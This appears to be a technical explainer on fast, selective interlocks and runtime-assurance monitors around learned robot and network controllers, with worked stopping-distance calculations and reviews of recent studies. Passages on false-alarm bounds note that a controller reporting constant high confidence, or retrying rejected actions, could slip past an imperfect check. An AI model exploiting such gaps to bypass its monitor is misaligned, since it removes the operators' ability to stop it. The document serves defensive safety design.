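# Designing fast automatic shutdown and interlocks for learned controllers under human oversight

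## What an interlock does and why speed, selectivity and oversight conflict

An interlock is a mechanism, separate from a machine's controller, that stops or overrides the controller when a stated condition holds. Lifts, industrial presses and particle accelerators all have them. Some engineers, including Hobbs, Mote and colleagues in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), use the word only for mechanisms that prevent two states from occurring together, such as a lift moving with its doors open. The broad sense is more useful when the controller is a trained model, because such a model can go wrong in many more ways than a short list of forbidden pairs would cover.

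### Learned controllers, and why nobody can fully check them first

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs drive a physical process or take actions in a computer system, and whose behaviour nobody has fully verified. Robot policies known as vision-language-action models are one example. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes them as taking in an instruction in ordinary language, current camera images and readings such as the robot's joint angles, and producing a fairly high-level command, such as a small displacement of the hand. Engineers train these models on recorded demonstrations until their actions statistically resemble what the demonstrators did in the same situation.

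That procedure does not enforce safety once the robot is running. A model can match its demonstrations closely and still move dangerously in a situation they didn't cover. Such situations arise easily. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it, and that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can.

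Testing alone can show that a learned controller meets modest safety requirements, but it is impractical for strict ones. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation rule that failures breaking a safety constraint must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous running, and retraining the model arguably means the testing has to start over.

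Mathematical proof is the other option, and it works on small networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, cite a study in which researchers verified safety properties of a learned controller for automatic emergency braking. But *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) calls it infeasible, with current tools, to verify robot policies built end to end on foundation models (large, general-purpose pretrained networks), because safety-critical choices are entangled with vision and language in the same network. Zheng and colleagues add that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to specify correct behaviour, a problem that faster proof tools would not remove.

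So engineers tend to leave the model unproven and surround it with a small mechanism they can check. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes this approach for mobile phone networks, where learned policies act on a control loop of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Engineers there verify the fallback and the rule for switching to it rather than the policy itself. This is feasible because both are small pieces of deterministic code. If the safety argument rests entirely on the outer mechanism, the owner can retrain or replace the model without making the argument again, which is useful when models are updated often. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns, however, that a widely used way of certifying such systems removes this benefit, so a designer has to check that it holds in each case.

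There is decent evidence that an outer layer helps. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter around an existing robot policy and raised its collision avoidance rate on a benchmark from 23.1% to 91.2% without retraining the policy. But the remaining failure rate of almost 9% is far too high for an arm working next to people, and a filter that relies on perception data can inherit errors in that data. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 already impose requirements on force limiting, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops for industrial robots.

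### One trip, from sensor to reset

The Detector Safety System of ATLAS, a large particle detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, is a clear example of an interlock, although it involves no machine learning. ATLAS sits in a cavern 100 metres underground that nobody can enter during operation. *The Detector Safety System of the ATLAS experiment* (Beltramello, Burckhart and colleagues, 2009) describes three systems with separate jobs. A control system of about 200 PCs runs the experiment, the Detector Safety System protects the equipment, and a CERN-wide alarm system covers fire, smoke and other dangers to people.

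Suppose the cooling for a rack of electronics fails. The cooling system reports its status through an electrical loop that normally carries current, and the failure opens the loop. Two redundant processors, one on the surface and one underground, run identical programs that read every sensor in turn, which typically takes half a second. A table of rules links alarms to actions, and the rule for this alarm opens a switch that cuts power to the rack. The designers guarantee a reaction in less than one second. An automatic interlock action like this is called a trip.

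Both switches stay closed in normal operation, so a cut cable or disconnected sensor shuts the equipment down just as a real fault would.

The trip is then latched, meaning that it stays in force until someone with authority deliberately clears it (the reset). At ATLAS, an expert finds and removes the fault. The shift leader responsible for safety acknowledges the alarm once its cause is clear, then consults the expert and acknowledges the action. The equipment can come back into use only after that, and the safety system never switches anything back on by itself.

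The hardware can respond in one second, but designers may deliberately choose a slower response for some faults. The rules allow a programmed delay of up to 30 minutes before an alarm counts, to filter out brief fluctuations, and another of up to 30 minutes before the action, partly so that the control system can carry out an orderly shutdown first.

The safety system is strictly separate from the control system. It has its own sensors and battery-backed power, and it does not depend on a computer network. It sends information to the control system but accepts no software input from any other system, so a crash or a bad command in the control system cannot disable the protection. ATLAS uses the same separation on a smaller scale in its innermost detector layer, where temperature readings go separately to the control software and to a hardware-only interlock (*Production and Integration of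 the ATLAS Insertable B-Layer*, 2018). *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the same division at CMS, the other large general-purpose detector on the ring. There, an abnormal reading in the control system may lead only to an alarm or an operator's decision, while one in the safety system triggers a fixed protective action.

An interlock can fail to act when a dangerous condition calls for it, which is a failure on demand, or it can act when nothing dangerous is happening, which is a spurious trip. Beltramello and colleagues report no failures on demand in more than three years, and three unnecessary shutdowns of the whole experiment. These happened when someone pressed the emergency button by mistake, when a back-up generator did not start and the safety system lost power, and when someone broke the redundant cabling while adding a unit. None of them harmed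 the detector. The last two are arguably not spurious trips, since it is not obviously safe to run an experiment whose protection has just lost power. The record comes from the system's own builders and covers too short a period to reveal much about rare failures.

Spurious trips matter even when they cause no damage, because they may lead people to disable the system. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who expected that pilots would switch off an automatic recovery system after a single false activation.

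### When cutting the power is not enough

A safe state is any condition in which the process can stay without causing harm. A rack of electronics is safe with the power off, but an aircraft in flight is not, and a robot arm holding something heavy over a bench may not be. For a fixed-wing aircraft, the safe state might be a steady circle at a safe height. Reaching that state takes active control, which something other than the learned controller has to supply.

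The usual arrangement is runtime assurance, also called the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. It has an unverified controller, a monitor, a fallback controller and a switch. On each cycle, the unverified controller proposes a command. The monitor checks the state of the process, and often the proposed command as well, against a boundary computed in advance or during operation. While the process is well inside the boundary, the command passes through unchanged. Near the boundary, the switch hands control to the fallback controller, which is simpler, usually much better verified, and performs an action such as braking or hovering. Some versions modify the command instead of replacing it, and designs differ on when to hand control back. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because however capable the learned controller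 is, its commands reach the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold.

Where should the boundary lie? Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, and it is already beyond saving. The states that matter are those from which the fallback controller can still keep the process safe, and these make up the recoverable set. For a vehicle closing on an obstacle at speed *v*, at distance *d*, with maximum braking *a*, the recoverable set is every state in which

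*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

and the monitor has to trip before the vehicle crosses that curve, which can be a long way from the wall. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance needed. Any delay in noticing the problem or in throwing the switch uses up distance too, and this gives every interlock a time budget: the longest time that may pass between the start of a fault and the effective stop.

### Three demands on one time budget

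A hypothetical site illustrates the difficulty. It has three cells with four robot arms in each, and all twelve arms run the same trained policy. Each arm has an interlock that can stop that arm, each cell has one that can stop its four arms, and the site has one that can stop everything. One operator oversees the whole site.

Each arm, each cell and the site as a whole is a zone, a part of the system that can stop without stopping the rest. Selectivity means that a trip stops only the smallest zone containing the fault. The vocabulary comes from electrical protection, where engineers arrange circuit breakers so that a short circuit in one room cuts power only to that room. They can do this by making the upstream breaker wait briefly, which slows its response, or by having the downstream breaker signal it to wait, which requires a working communication link.

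Suppose one arm closes its gripper and fails to secure the object. Gao and colleagues use this example to separate an outcome from its cause. The missed grasp looks the same whether the robot's estimate of the object's position was out of date, the grip was wrong for the object, or the movement came too late. Stopping the arm is the right response if the cause lies in that arm, but if it lies in the trained policy, eleven other arms are still running the same policy. The failure of several components at once for one shared reason is called common-cause failure, and *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, too, the main worry about it is software faults present in every identical copy.

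Finding out which case applies takes time. Haslbeck, Solans Sánchez and colleagues write in *The ATLAS Alarm Helper* that protection at ATLAS is automatic to avoid the delay of human reactions. Operators trace faults with a separate program, a model of the infrastructure with more than 13,000 elements and 89,000 relationships. Given a set of faulty objects, it lists possible points of failure within several minutes. The automatic trip takes under a second, so diagnosis is at least a few hundred times slower.

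Some of the search for a point of failure can happen in advance. By May 2023 the ATLAS team had found that 412 combinations of alarms could each have only one point of failure, and another 172 only two, so a lookup can replace the search in those cases. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants stops that are both quick and selective, but it depends on a detailed map of the system's connections, and nobody has such a map for a large neural network.

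Human judgement is slower still, but it adds information that the sensors do not measure. Haslbeck and colleagues reviewed 3,071 safety events from January 2018 to May 2023 and found that only about a quarter were unexpected. The rest came from planned work, typically because someone had switched equipment off without first masking its signals. To tell a harmless alarm from a real one, an operator therefore has to know who is working on what that morning. Masking a signal is a bypass, which temporarily disables an interlock. A maintenance mode instead makes interlocks trip faster and more broadly while people or untested parts are exposed.

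Speed, selectivity and oversight conflict because they must share the same few seconds or milliseconds. A fast trip leaves no time to locate the fault or ask anyone. A selective trip needs either extra time or communication between interlocks. Asking the operator takes longer than either kind of trip, and the invented site has only one operator.

A supervisor who reacts quickly is still of little use without a direct way to stop the machine. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 incident from May 2016 that illustrates this. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover three times. At the moment of the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.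 The incident is weaker evidence of slow human reactions than it seems, because the instructor had noticed the danger by 12,500 feet and gave the right order, but only the unconscious student could carry it out.

Some hazards leave more time. *Integration and Conventional Systems at STAR* describes the interlocks of STAR, a detector at the RHIC collider in the United States, where some conditions produce a warning and leave time for people to correct them, while others trigger immediate action. Sakharov states the underlying test for underground leaks of gas that displaces oxygen: detection, alarm and evacuation must together take less time than the air takes to become dangerous. Where a credible leak could make the air dangerous before everyone gets out, he recommends keeping people out of the area entirely.

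## Working out how fast the interlock must act

The time budget depends on the process, not on the speed of the electronics. A designer works out how long the process takes to get from the start of a fault to harm if nothing intervenes, then subtracts the time the stop itself takes. The remaining time has to cover detection (noticing the fault), logic (deciding to trip) and actuation (getting the brake, valve or switch to start working).

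Suppose a filling valve sticks open and the tank will overflow in 40 seconds. The shut-off valve needs 15 seconds to close, so 25 seconds remain. If the level sensor takes up to 5 seconds to register the rise and the shut-off motor takes 2 seconds to start, the logic has 18 seconds to trigger the shutdown. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because the flow falls while the valve is closing, but an error in that direction is acceptable for an interlock.

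### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

Al-Eryani uses three nested sets to define where a trip has to happen. The safe set *S* contains every state that does not itself count as harm, such as a collision or an overload. The recoverable set described earlier is *R*. The trigger set *T* contains the states in which the monitor does nothing, and it trips as soon as the process leaves *T*. A sound design needs

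*T* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *S*

so that the process is still recoverable whenever the monitor is quiet.

Putting the trip at the edge of *S* is a common error, and Al-Eryani calls such a trip "late by construction". Like the speeding car two feet from the wall, the process can still be in *S* when it is too late to save it.

How much smaller *R* is than *S* depends on the strength of the fallback. Al-Eryani models a mobile network in which cells pass excess load to their neighbours. In one version, the worst pattern of excess load grows by 8% per control step. If overload begins at a level of 1, the fallback must remove at least 0.08 per step to hold the network there, and if it can't, *R* is strictly smaller than *S*. In a less stable version, where the worst pattern grows by 48% per step, the fallback must remove at least 0.48.

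*R* can also change while the system runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a design with several fallback controllers, each with its own certified region. The software works out which regions hold under current conditions and can switch between fallbacks as the process settles.

After the process leaves *T*, the learned controller still controls it until the fallback takes effect, and the designer has to assume that the controller does the worst thing it can during that delay. *T* can therefore include only states from which the worst excursion during the whole delay still ends inside *R*, so a longer delay makes *T* smaller.

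Estimation lag also counts as delay. A monitor that reconstructs the state from its last *L* samples gets the state from *L* − 1 samples ago. Al-Eryani simulated two versions of one monitor under the same attack on its sensors. The version that carried its estimate forward to the present tripped at step 13, and the load peaked at 58% of the limit. The version that used the old estimate tripped at step 18, two steps after the network had left the safe set. The simulated network had only six cells and was the very unstable variant, so the size of the difference probably doesn't apply to other networks, but the lag affects any monitor that smooths its readings.

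Moving the trigger outward to avoid spurious trips leaves less margin for the shutdown to take effect, so a less accurate detector needs a faster shutdown. Al-Eryani's main theorem assumes zero reaction delay, and he leaves the formula for the longest tolerable delay to a companion paper still in preparation.

### A worked example: stopping an arm

The tip of one of the twelve arms at the hypothetical site is moving at 1 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross. The learned controller can accelerate it at 4 m/s², up to a top speed of 2 m/s, and the brakes slow it at 5 m/s². Detection takes 20 ms, logic takes 10 ms, and the brakes need 70 ms to grip, for a total delay of 100 ms.

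- Distance covered during the delay: 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.12 m
- Speed when the brakes grip: 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 m/s
- Braking distance: 1.4² ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.196 m

The interlock must therefore trip about 0.32 m before the boundary. Assuming a constant speed would give only 0.20 m. The assumption that the arm keeps accelerating is reasonable because some robot policies commit to a whole sequence of future actions from a single observation, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes, and may not correct themselves in time.

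With a delay of 500 ms, the arm reaches its top speed of 2 m/s after 0.25 seconds, having covered 0.375 m. It then travels another 0.5 m at that speed before the brakes grip, and 0.4 m more while braking. The last row is calculated the same way, using 2 seconds as a round figure for the total delay when a person has to notice the problem and press a button.

| Total delay | Distance during the delay | Speed when the brakes grip | Braking distance | Trip must come before the boundary by |
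|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.12 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.32 m |
| 500 ms | 0.875 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.28 m |
| 2 s | 3.875 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 4.28 m |

A person is too slow to be part of this stop. With a person involved, the interlock on an arm with a 1.5 m reach would have to trip more than 4 m before the boundary, further than the arm can move in a straight line. Even the 500 ms version would take up most of the arm's working space. A person can still decide how to handle faults that take minutes to cause harm, or what happens once the arm has stopped.

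Slowing the arm changes how fast the interlock must act. If a separate mechanism limits the tip to 0.25 m/s, the tip travels 0.51 m with a 2-second delay, instead of 4.28 m. Something outside the learned controller has to enforce this limit, because the calculation assumes the controller may do the worst thing it can.

Designers often have to run the calculation backwards, because the layout of the cell fixes the distance and they need the delay. With 0.5 m to the boundary, the longest tolerable delay *t* satisfies

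*t* + 2*t*² + (1 + 4*t*)² ÷ 10 = 0.5

which gives *t* ≈ 0.167 seconds. The brakes use 70 ms of that, and 97 ms remain for detection and logic.

The calculation for a moving machine should use distances, because subtracting times, as with the tank, doesn't account for the machine covering less ground as it brakes. Without braking, the arm would reach the boundary in 0.31 seconds, and in the calculation above it takes 0.33 seconds to stop. Subtracting these times would wrongly suggest that no interlock could work.

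### Dividing up the delay

In the 100 ms example, delay accounts for just over two-thirds of the 0.32 m, since an arm that braked at once would need only 0.10 m. Near 100 ms, each extra millisecond of delay adds about 2.5 mm. Halving the combined time for detection and logic would save roughly 4 cm, while brakes that grip twice as fast would save about 8 cm, so money may be better spent on the brakes than on a faster processor.

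Software systems have a similar split. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) writes the constraint for mobile networks as

*T*(decision) + *T*(assurance) + *T*(enforcement) ≤ *T*(control)

where assurance means the safety check and *T*(control) is the period of the control loop. A loop that runs every 100 ms therefore does not give its monitor 100 ms. Fast loops may have time only for simple comparisons with the current network state, and deeper checks for conflicts between decisions have to run in slower loops.

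Measurements can show that the slowest step is not the expected one. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) tested an arbiter that coordinates AI agents controlling a mobile network, and identified the delivery of the arbiter's decisions as the bottleneck. Delivery meant writing a file and waiting for the base station software to reload it, which took a median of 265 ms and at most 339 ms over 750 measurements. The arbiter's own computing time was negligible. However, the agents act only once every 5 seconds, and that interval makes up most of the estimated 7-second loop delay.

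The same applies to any monitor that checks at intervals. A fault that begins just after one check is not detected until the next one, so the detection share should include the full interval. A selective scheme that makes an upper-level interlock wait for a lower one adds that wait to the logic share.

### Worst-case and average delay

These calculations must use the longest delay that can occur. Suppose the arm's interlock usually takes 100 ms but occasionally takes 200 ms. With the longer delay, the arm needs 0.60 m to stop, so an interlock that trips 0.32 m from the boundary would let the arm cross it by almost 0.29 m.

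The longest delay is harder to find than the average because, even after 750 measurements, a busier network or a background task could produce a longer delay than any recorded. One remedy is to treat a late response as a fault. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) models a switch that hands control from a learned controller to a rule-based one once a delay passes a set limit. This limit caps how long the system waits for the learned controller, so the designer can enter it in the time budget and add the time the switch takes.

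*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) includes the time a switch takes in the trigger condition. The car in the paper can hand its trajectory planning to a server over a 5G link, which raises its response time from 0.319 to 0.450 seconds. The rule for a safe following distance resembles the arm calculation. It assumes that the car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate.

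To apply this rule, the software first checks whether the distance is long enough for the slower remote response. If it isn't, the software checks again using the local response time plus the time needed to switch back. If the distance passes this second check, the car keeps using the server but starts its own planner at a low update rate, ready to take over. If it fails, the car switches back and brakes. Starting the planner early cut the average switching time from 96 to 54 ms.

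In eight test drives on public roads, this middle stage avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and prepared the car for a necessary one six times. In the other four of the ten dangerous situations, conditions went straight from safe to dangerous, leaving no time to prepare. The switch would then take the longer 96 ms, but the trigger in the simulations allows only 54 ms.

Another weakness is that Dehler and colleagues use the 99th percentile for response times but only the average for switching times. One response in a hundred is slower than the 99th percentile, which at ten responses a second means about 360 late responses an hour. They argue that the next response comes 0.1 seconds later and will very likely be on time. This would be a good argument if late responses were scattered at random, but they also note that dense traffic increases latency, so late responses probably cluster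 when other cars are close.

### Safety certificates that expire

A safety certificate is a proof that a controller will keep the process safe from its current state. Usually the certificate is treated as either valid or invalid, which doesn't show how long it will stay valid. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, describes a car whose software needs 20 ms to compute and check a new control law when the current certificate has only 19 ms left. A check that returns only "valid" would not reveal that it is already too late to have the new control law ready before the certificate expires.

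Malik's solution is to convert the margin from distance into time before the system runs. Let *h* be the remaining margin and *α*(*s*) the fastest rate at which a margin of size *s* can shrink. The certificate then stays valid for at least

*Φ*(*h*) = ∫₀ʰ d*s* ÷ *α*(*s*)

seconds. For his car-following example this works out as *Φ*(*h*) = (√(16 + 16*h*) − 4) ÷ 8, so a margin of 3 m lasts at least half a second. The software requests a new control law when *Φ* falls to the worst-case time for computing, checking and installing one, plus two sampling intervals. If *Φ* falls to a single sampling interval, the fallback takes over.

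In his simulated braking test, triggers based on distance alone fired too late at every setting, while there were no violations with the time-based trigger. It matched a method that simulates the car's motion at every check, and took 2 microseconds per check instead of 121. The test is a light one, though, because the new trigger needed to request a control law only at the longest computing time and the longest sampling interval.

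Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify the trusted recovery mode instead of the learned controller. They measure how far the robot has strayed from a path that the recovery mode can follow, and set a limit on that measure. If *D* is the gap to the limit, *r* the rate at which the gap is closing and *L* the fastest that this rate can change, the learned controller can safely continue for

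(√(*r*² + 2*LD*) − *r*) ÷ *L*

seconds. This has the same form as the arm calculation. With 1 m/s, 4 m/s² and a gap of 0.375 m it gives 0.25 seconds, which is when the arm reached its top speed. The guarantee depends on a trustworthy value for *L* and a bound on disturbances. Berrueta and colleagues also tested the method on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, and it repeatedly recovered the car from driving near the limits of its grip.

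A third method, gatekeeper, uses simulation to search for the longest time that the normal controller can run before the backup must take over, up to a chosen horizon (*Backup-Based Safety Filters*, 2026). The horizon matters for any monitor that predicts. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared horizons of 1 to 8 steps and found that the shortest ones reacted too late. In runs without faults, the share of acceptable actions that the monitor rejected rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. The fall is hard to explain and may be noise, since the reported success rates are all consistent with only six runs per setting.

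None of these three methods allows for the time the final switch takes. Malik's proof and the model by Berrueta and colleagues both treat the switch as instantaneous, although Malik's car example includes 0.18 seconds of reaction time in its distance margin. Gatekeeper, as the review describes it, lets the normal controller continue whenever the certified time is above zero, however short.

A designer can correct for this by raising the threshold. For an arm whose brakes take 70 ms to grip and whose monitor checks every 10 ms, the fallback should take over once the certified time drops to 80 ms. The designer then has to confirm that the fallback can recover from every state the arm might reach in those 80 ms.

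## Choosing what the interlock watches and where it trips

The time budget determines how early the interlock must trip, but the monitor has to detect that point from sensor readings. It can track a physical quantity, a forecast of that quantity, or signs that the trained model has become unreliable. These signals catch different faults, and those that give earlier warning usually cause more false alarms.

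### Three kinds of trip signal

The simplest interlock trips when a physical measurement, such as position, pressure or temperature, passes a set limit. It works whatever caused the fault, so an arm that enters a forbidden area trips the same limit whether the camera, the policy or a joint has failed. An engineer can check the whole rule by hand, and the sensor can be separate from the controller, as at ATLAS. But the only warning it gives is the margin built into the limit, and it misses any danger that no sensor measures, as when a gripper with a force limit picks up the wrong bottle.

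A predictive monitor runs a model of the process forward and trips if the forecast crosses a limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, the source of the horizon comparison above, also tested whether looking ahead helps. It gave a simulated car faulty route commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint, in 108 drives per monitor. A monitor that checked only the current state had a detection rate of 41%, but it often intervened too late. The car therefore completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that forecast the rest of the mission, the car completed 73%.

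But looking ahead was not enough alone. Another monitor, which forecast only collisions and similar driving hazards, detected none of the route faults, and the car completed 48% of its missions. All 108 drives came from three random seeds and three road layouts, so they provide narrower evidence than 108 independent drives would.

Forecasts matter most when a process becomes unrecoverable before it looks dangerous, as with a robot losing its balance. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a network to estimate whether a balancing controller could bring a 29-joint humanoid back to standing still within 3 seconds. The balancing controller takes over when the estimated recoverability is low or the estimate is too uncertain to trust.

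The uncertainty rule guards against a common weakness of learned monitors, which can be far too optimistic about states unlike their training data. But the rule would cause constant spurious trips if the training data were narrow, so Feng and colleagues trained a second policy to push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states that might still be recoverable. They ran the balancing controller from those states, retrained the monitor on the results, and repeated this until few new states turned up. The monitor also worked on a real robot without further training. Its estimate assumes random disturbances, because combining the worst case of every disturbance would leave hardly any recoverable states. The estimate is therefore weaker than the worst-case guarantees used earlier to place the trigger.

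Signs that a model is unreliable include unfamiliar inputs and disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models answering the same question. These signs can appear before anything has moved. But models trained on the same data may agree on a wrong action, and many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. The controller's confidence is a particularly poor basis for relaxing a check. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* points out that if high confidence waives the check, a controller that always reports high confidence always bypasses it.

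A violated barrier certificate is a more precise sign. A barrier certificate assigns every state a number that is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set and that must not rise, on average, from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting number, so a process that starts at 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving. When the number keeps rising, the process is no longer behaving as the certificate assumes.

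| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | How early it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Any fault that moves the measured quantity | Dangers that no sensor measures | By the margin built into the limit |
| Predicted violation | Faults that are heading towards a limit | Hazards that the forecasting model leaves out | Up to the forecast horizon, if the forecast is accurate |
| Unreliable model | Unfamiliar situations and changed behaviour | Confident errors, and faults that develop faster than the evidence | Sometimes before anything moves, sometimes too late |

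### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose the monitor on each of the twelve arms at the hypothetical site checks 50 times a second. That makes 12 × 50 × 86,400 = 51.8 million checks a day. A false-alarm rate of one in a million per check would cause about 52 spurious trips a day if the checks are independent. To limit spurious trips to one a year, the site would need a rate of about one in 19 billion.

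Real checks are not independent, because two checks 20 ms apart use almost the same readings. False alarms therefore tend to come in bursts. If a typical burst lasts half a second, or 25 checks, 52 false readings a day amount to about two trips, because the first false reading in each burst stops the arm. Counting separate trips per day of normal operation is therefore better than counting errors per check.

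A common way to reduce false trips is to require several alarms in a row. If errors are independent, a monitor that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would raise three in a row once in a billion. When errors come in bursts, the improvement is much smaller. Waiting for three alarms also adds 40 ms to detection, which moves the trip point about 11 cm further from the boundary in the earlier stopping example.

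Repeated attempts can also cause failures on demand. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* considers a check that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions. Some controllers propose another action whenever the check rejects one. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the check approves at least one is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. The safety of the system then depends on how many times the controller retries, which is the certification problem mentioned earlier.

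The solution is to work out a set of permitted actions before looking at any proposal, including only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the readings. If the true state is one of those, every action in the set is safe, however many proposals the controller makes. But this requires the ranges for all the readings to be correct at once. If thirteen independent readings each have a range that is correct 95% of the time, all thirteen ranges are correct together only 51% of the time.

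### Bounding false alarms over a whole run

Anytime-valid monitoring limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, however many checks it includes. It works like a series of bets against the safety certificate. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a robot climbing a hill. At each step the robot moves forward or slips back by the same distance, and the certificate holds as long as the chance of slipping is at most one in four.

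1. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each step it stakes part of its wealth on a slip. It may use past observations to choose the stake, but not the result of the coming step.
3. A slip scores +¾ and a forward step scores −¼. With half the wealth at stake, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875.
4. The monitor trips if its wealth reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm during the run. For *α* = 5%, it trips at 20.

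If the chance of slipping is exactly one in four, the average multiplier is ¼ × 1.375 + ¾ × 0.875 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it got there more often, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

Now suppose a steep stretch raises the chance of slipping to one in two. The wealth typically grows by almost 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps. With *α* = 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000, which the wealth takes about 75 steps to reach. Cutting the permitted false alarms fifty-fold makes detection about 2.3 times slower, which is worthwhile if the time budget allows the extra delay.

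The number of false alarms that *α* allows depends on what counts as a run. If the bet restarts every 15 seconds, twelve arms complete 69,120 runs a day, and an *α* of 0.1% allows up to 69 false alarms a day on average. With one bet per arm per day, the same *α* allows at most one about every 83 days on average.

Longer bets have a different problem. The wealth usually shrinks during normal operation, so it has a long way to rise when a fault begins. Giacobbe and colleagues address this by opening new betting accounts during the run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to recent observations and stops betting while the certificate's value is falling.

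Cao and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They trained one barrier certificate for each of three tasks, using 20 fault-free runs per task. Then they introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands by 90° or pushing its hand with a constant force. Testing each fault from ten starting positions per task gave 180 faulty runs of up to 15 seconds each. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

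The stop cut the number of runs in which the arm left its workspace from 83 of 180 to 19. When an alarm came before the arm would have left, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. In many of the missed cases, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough data to raise an alarm. A simple position limit suits these fast faults better, provided it leaves the arm enough room to brake.

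To get the good result, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, which keeps the 10% guarantee, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Cao and colleagues also prove that no fixed schedule of thresholds can drop below 1/*α* at any point and still keep the guarantee in every case.

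None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be close to 10%. The monitor also had exact values for 134 quantities in the simulator, including object positions. A monitor on a real arm would have to estimate many of these from sensor readings.

The guarantee covers false alarms only while the certificate is valid, and an invalid certificate does not always mean danger. In another test, Cao and colleagues invalidated the certificate by adding a disturbance to a simple mathematical system. The monitor tripped in 47% of a million runs, though none of the million would have left the safe set. The certificate was indeed invalid, but to an operator all of those trips would be spurious.

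### Is an alarm worth acting on?

An alarm that correctly predicts a failure is still useless if it comes too late or if acting on it does more harm than good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured both effects for two robot policies in simulation. They recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy at regular intervals. They then restarted from these saved states 128,340 times. In some restarts the robot carried on as before, and in others it first performed a fixed recovery manoeuvre in which it paused, put down anything it was holding, and drew back.

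Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the robot does after it. One policy failed 66 times on the harder set of tasks. Only 14 of those failures included a point at which the policy had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the recovery manoeuvre.

In the 14 cases, the last point at which recovery was still possible typically came at step 44 of 220. The monitor that trips when the robot's hand stops making progress detected failures at step 133 on average. The window is so short that an alarm at a random time would also be late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so late detection doesn't by itself show that the monitor is bad.

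Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared the penalty for stopping and restarting with the penalty for never intervening. They counted a reset as 1 unit and the time for a typical successful run as 0.1. When the progress monitor caught a failure, it saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. When it stopped a run that would have succeeded, the robot had to reset and do the task again, which added about 1.24 units and cancelled out the savings from roughly 14 correct alarms.

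About six runs succeeded for every one that failed, so the monitor could break even only if it interrupted no more than 1.01% of the successful runs, but it interrupted 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than about 3%.

Signals from inside the model did no better on these tests. One monitor used the policy's internal activations, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, but the rate on unfamiliar tasks was 26.5%. Another sampled eight actions from the policy and measured how much they disagreed. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, but using it was still estimated to be slightly worse overall than never intervening. On deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often, the activation monitor was sometimes better than never intervening.

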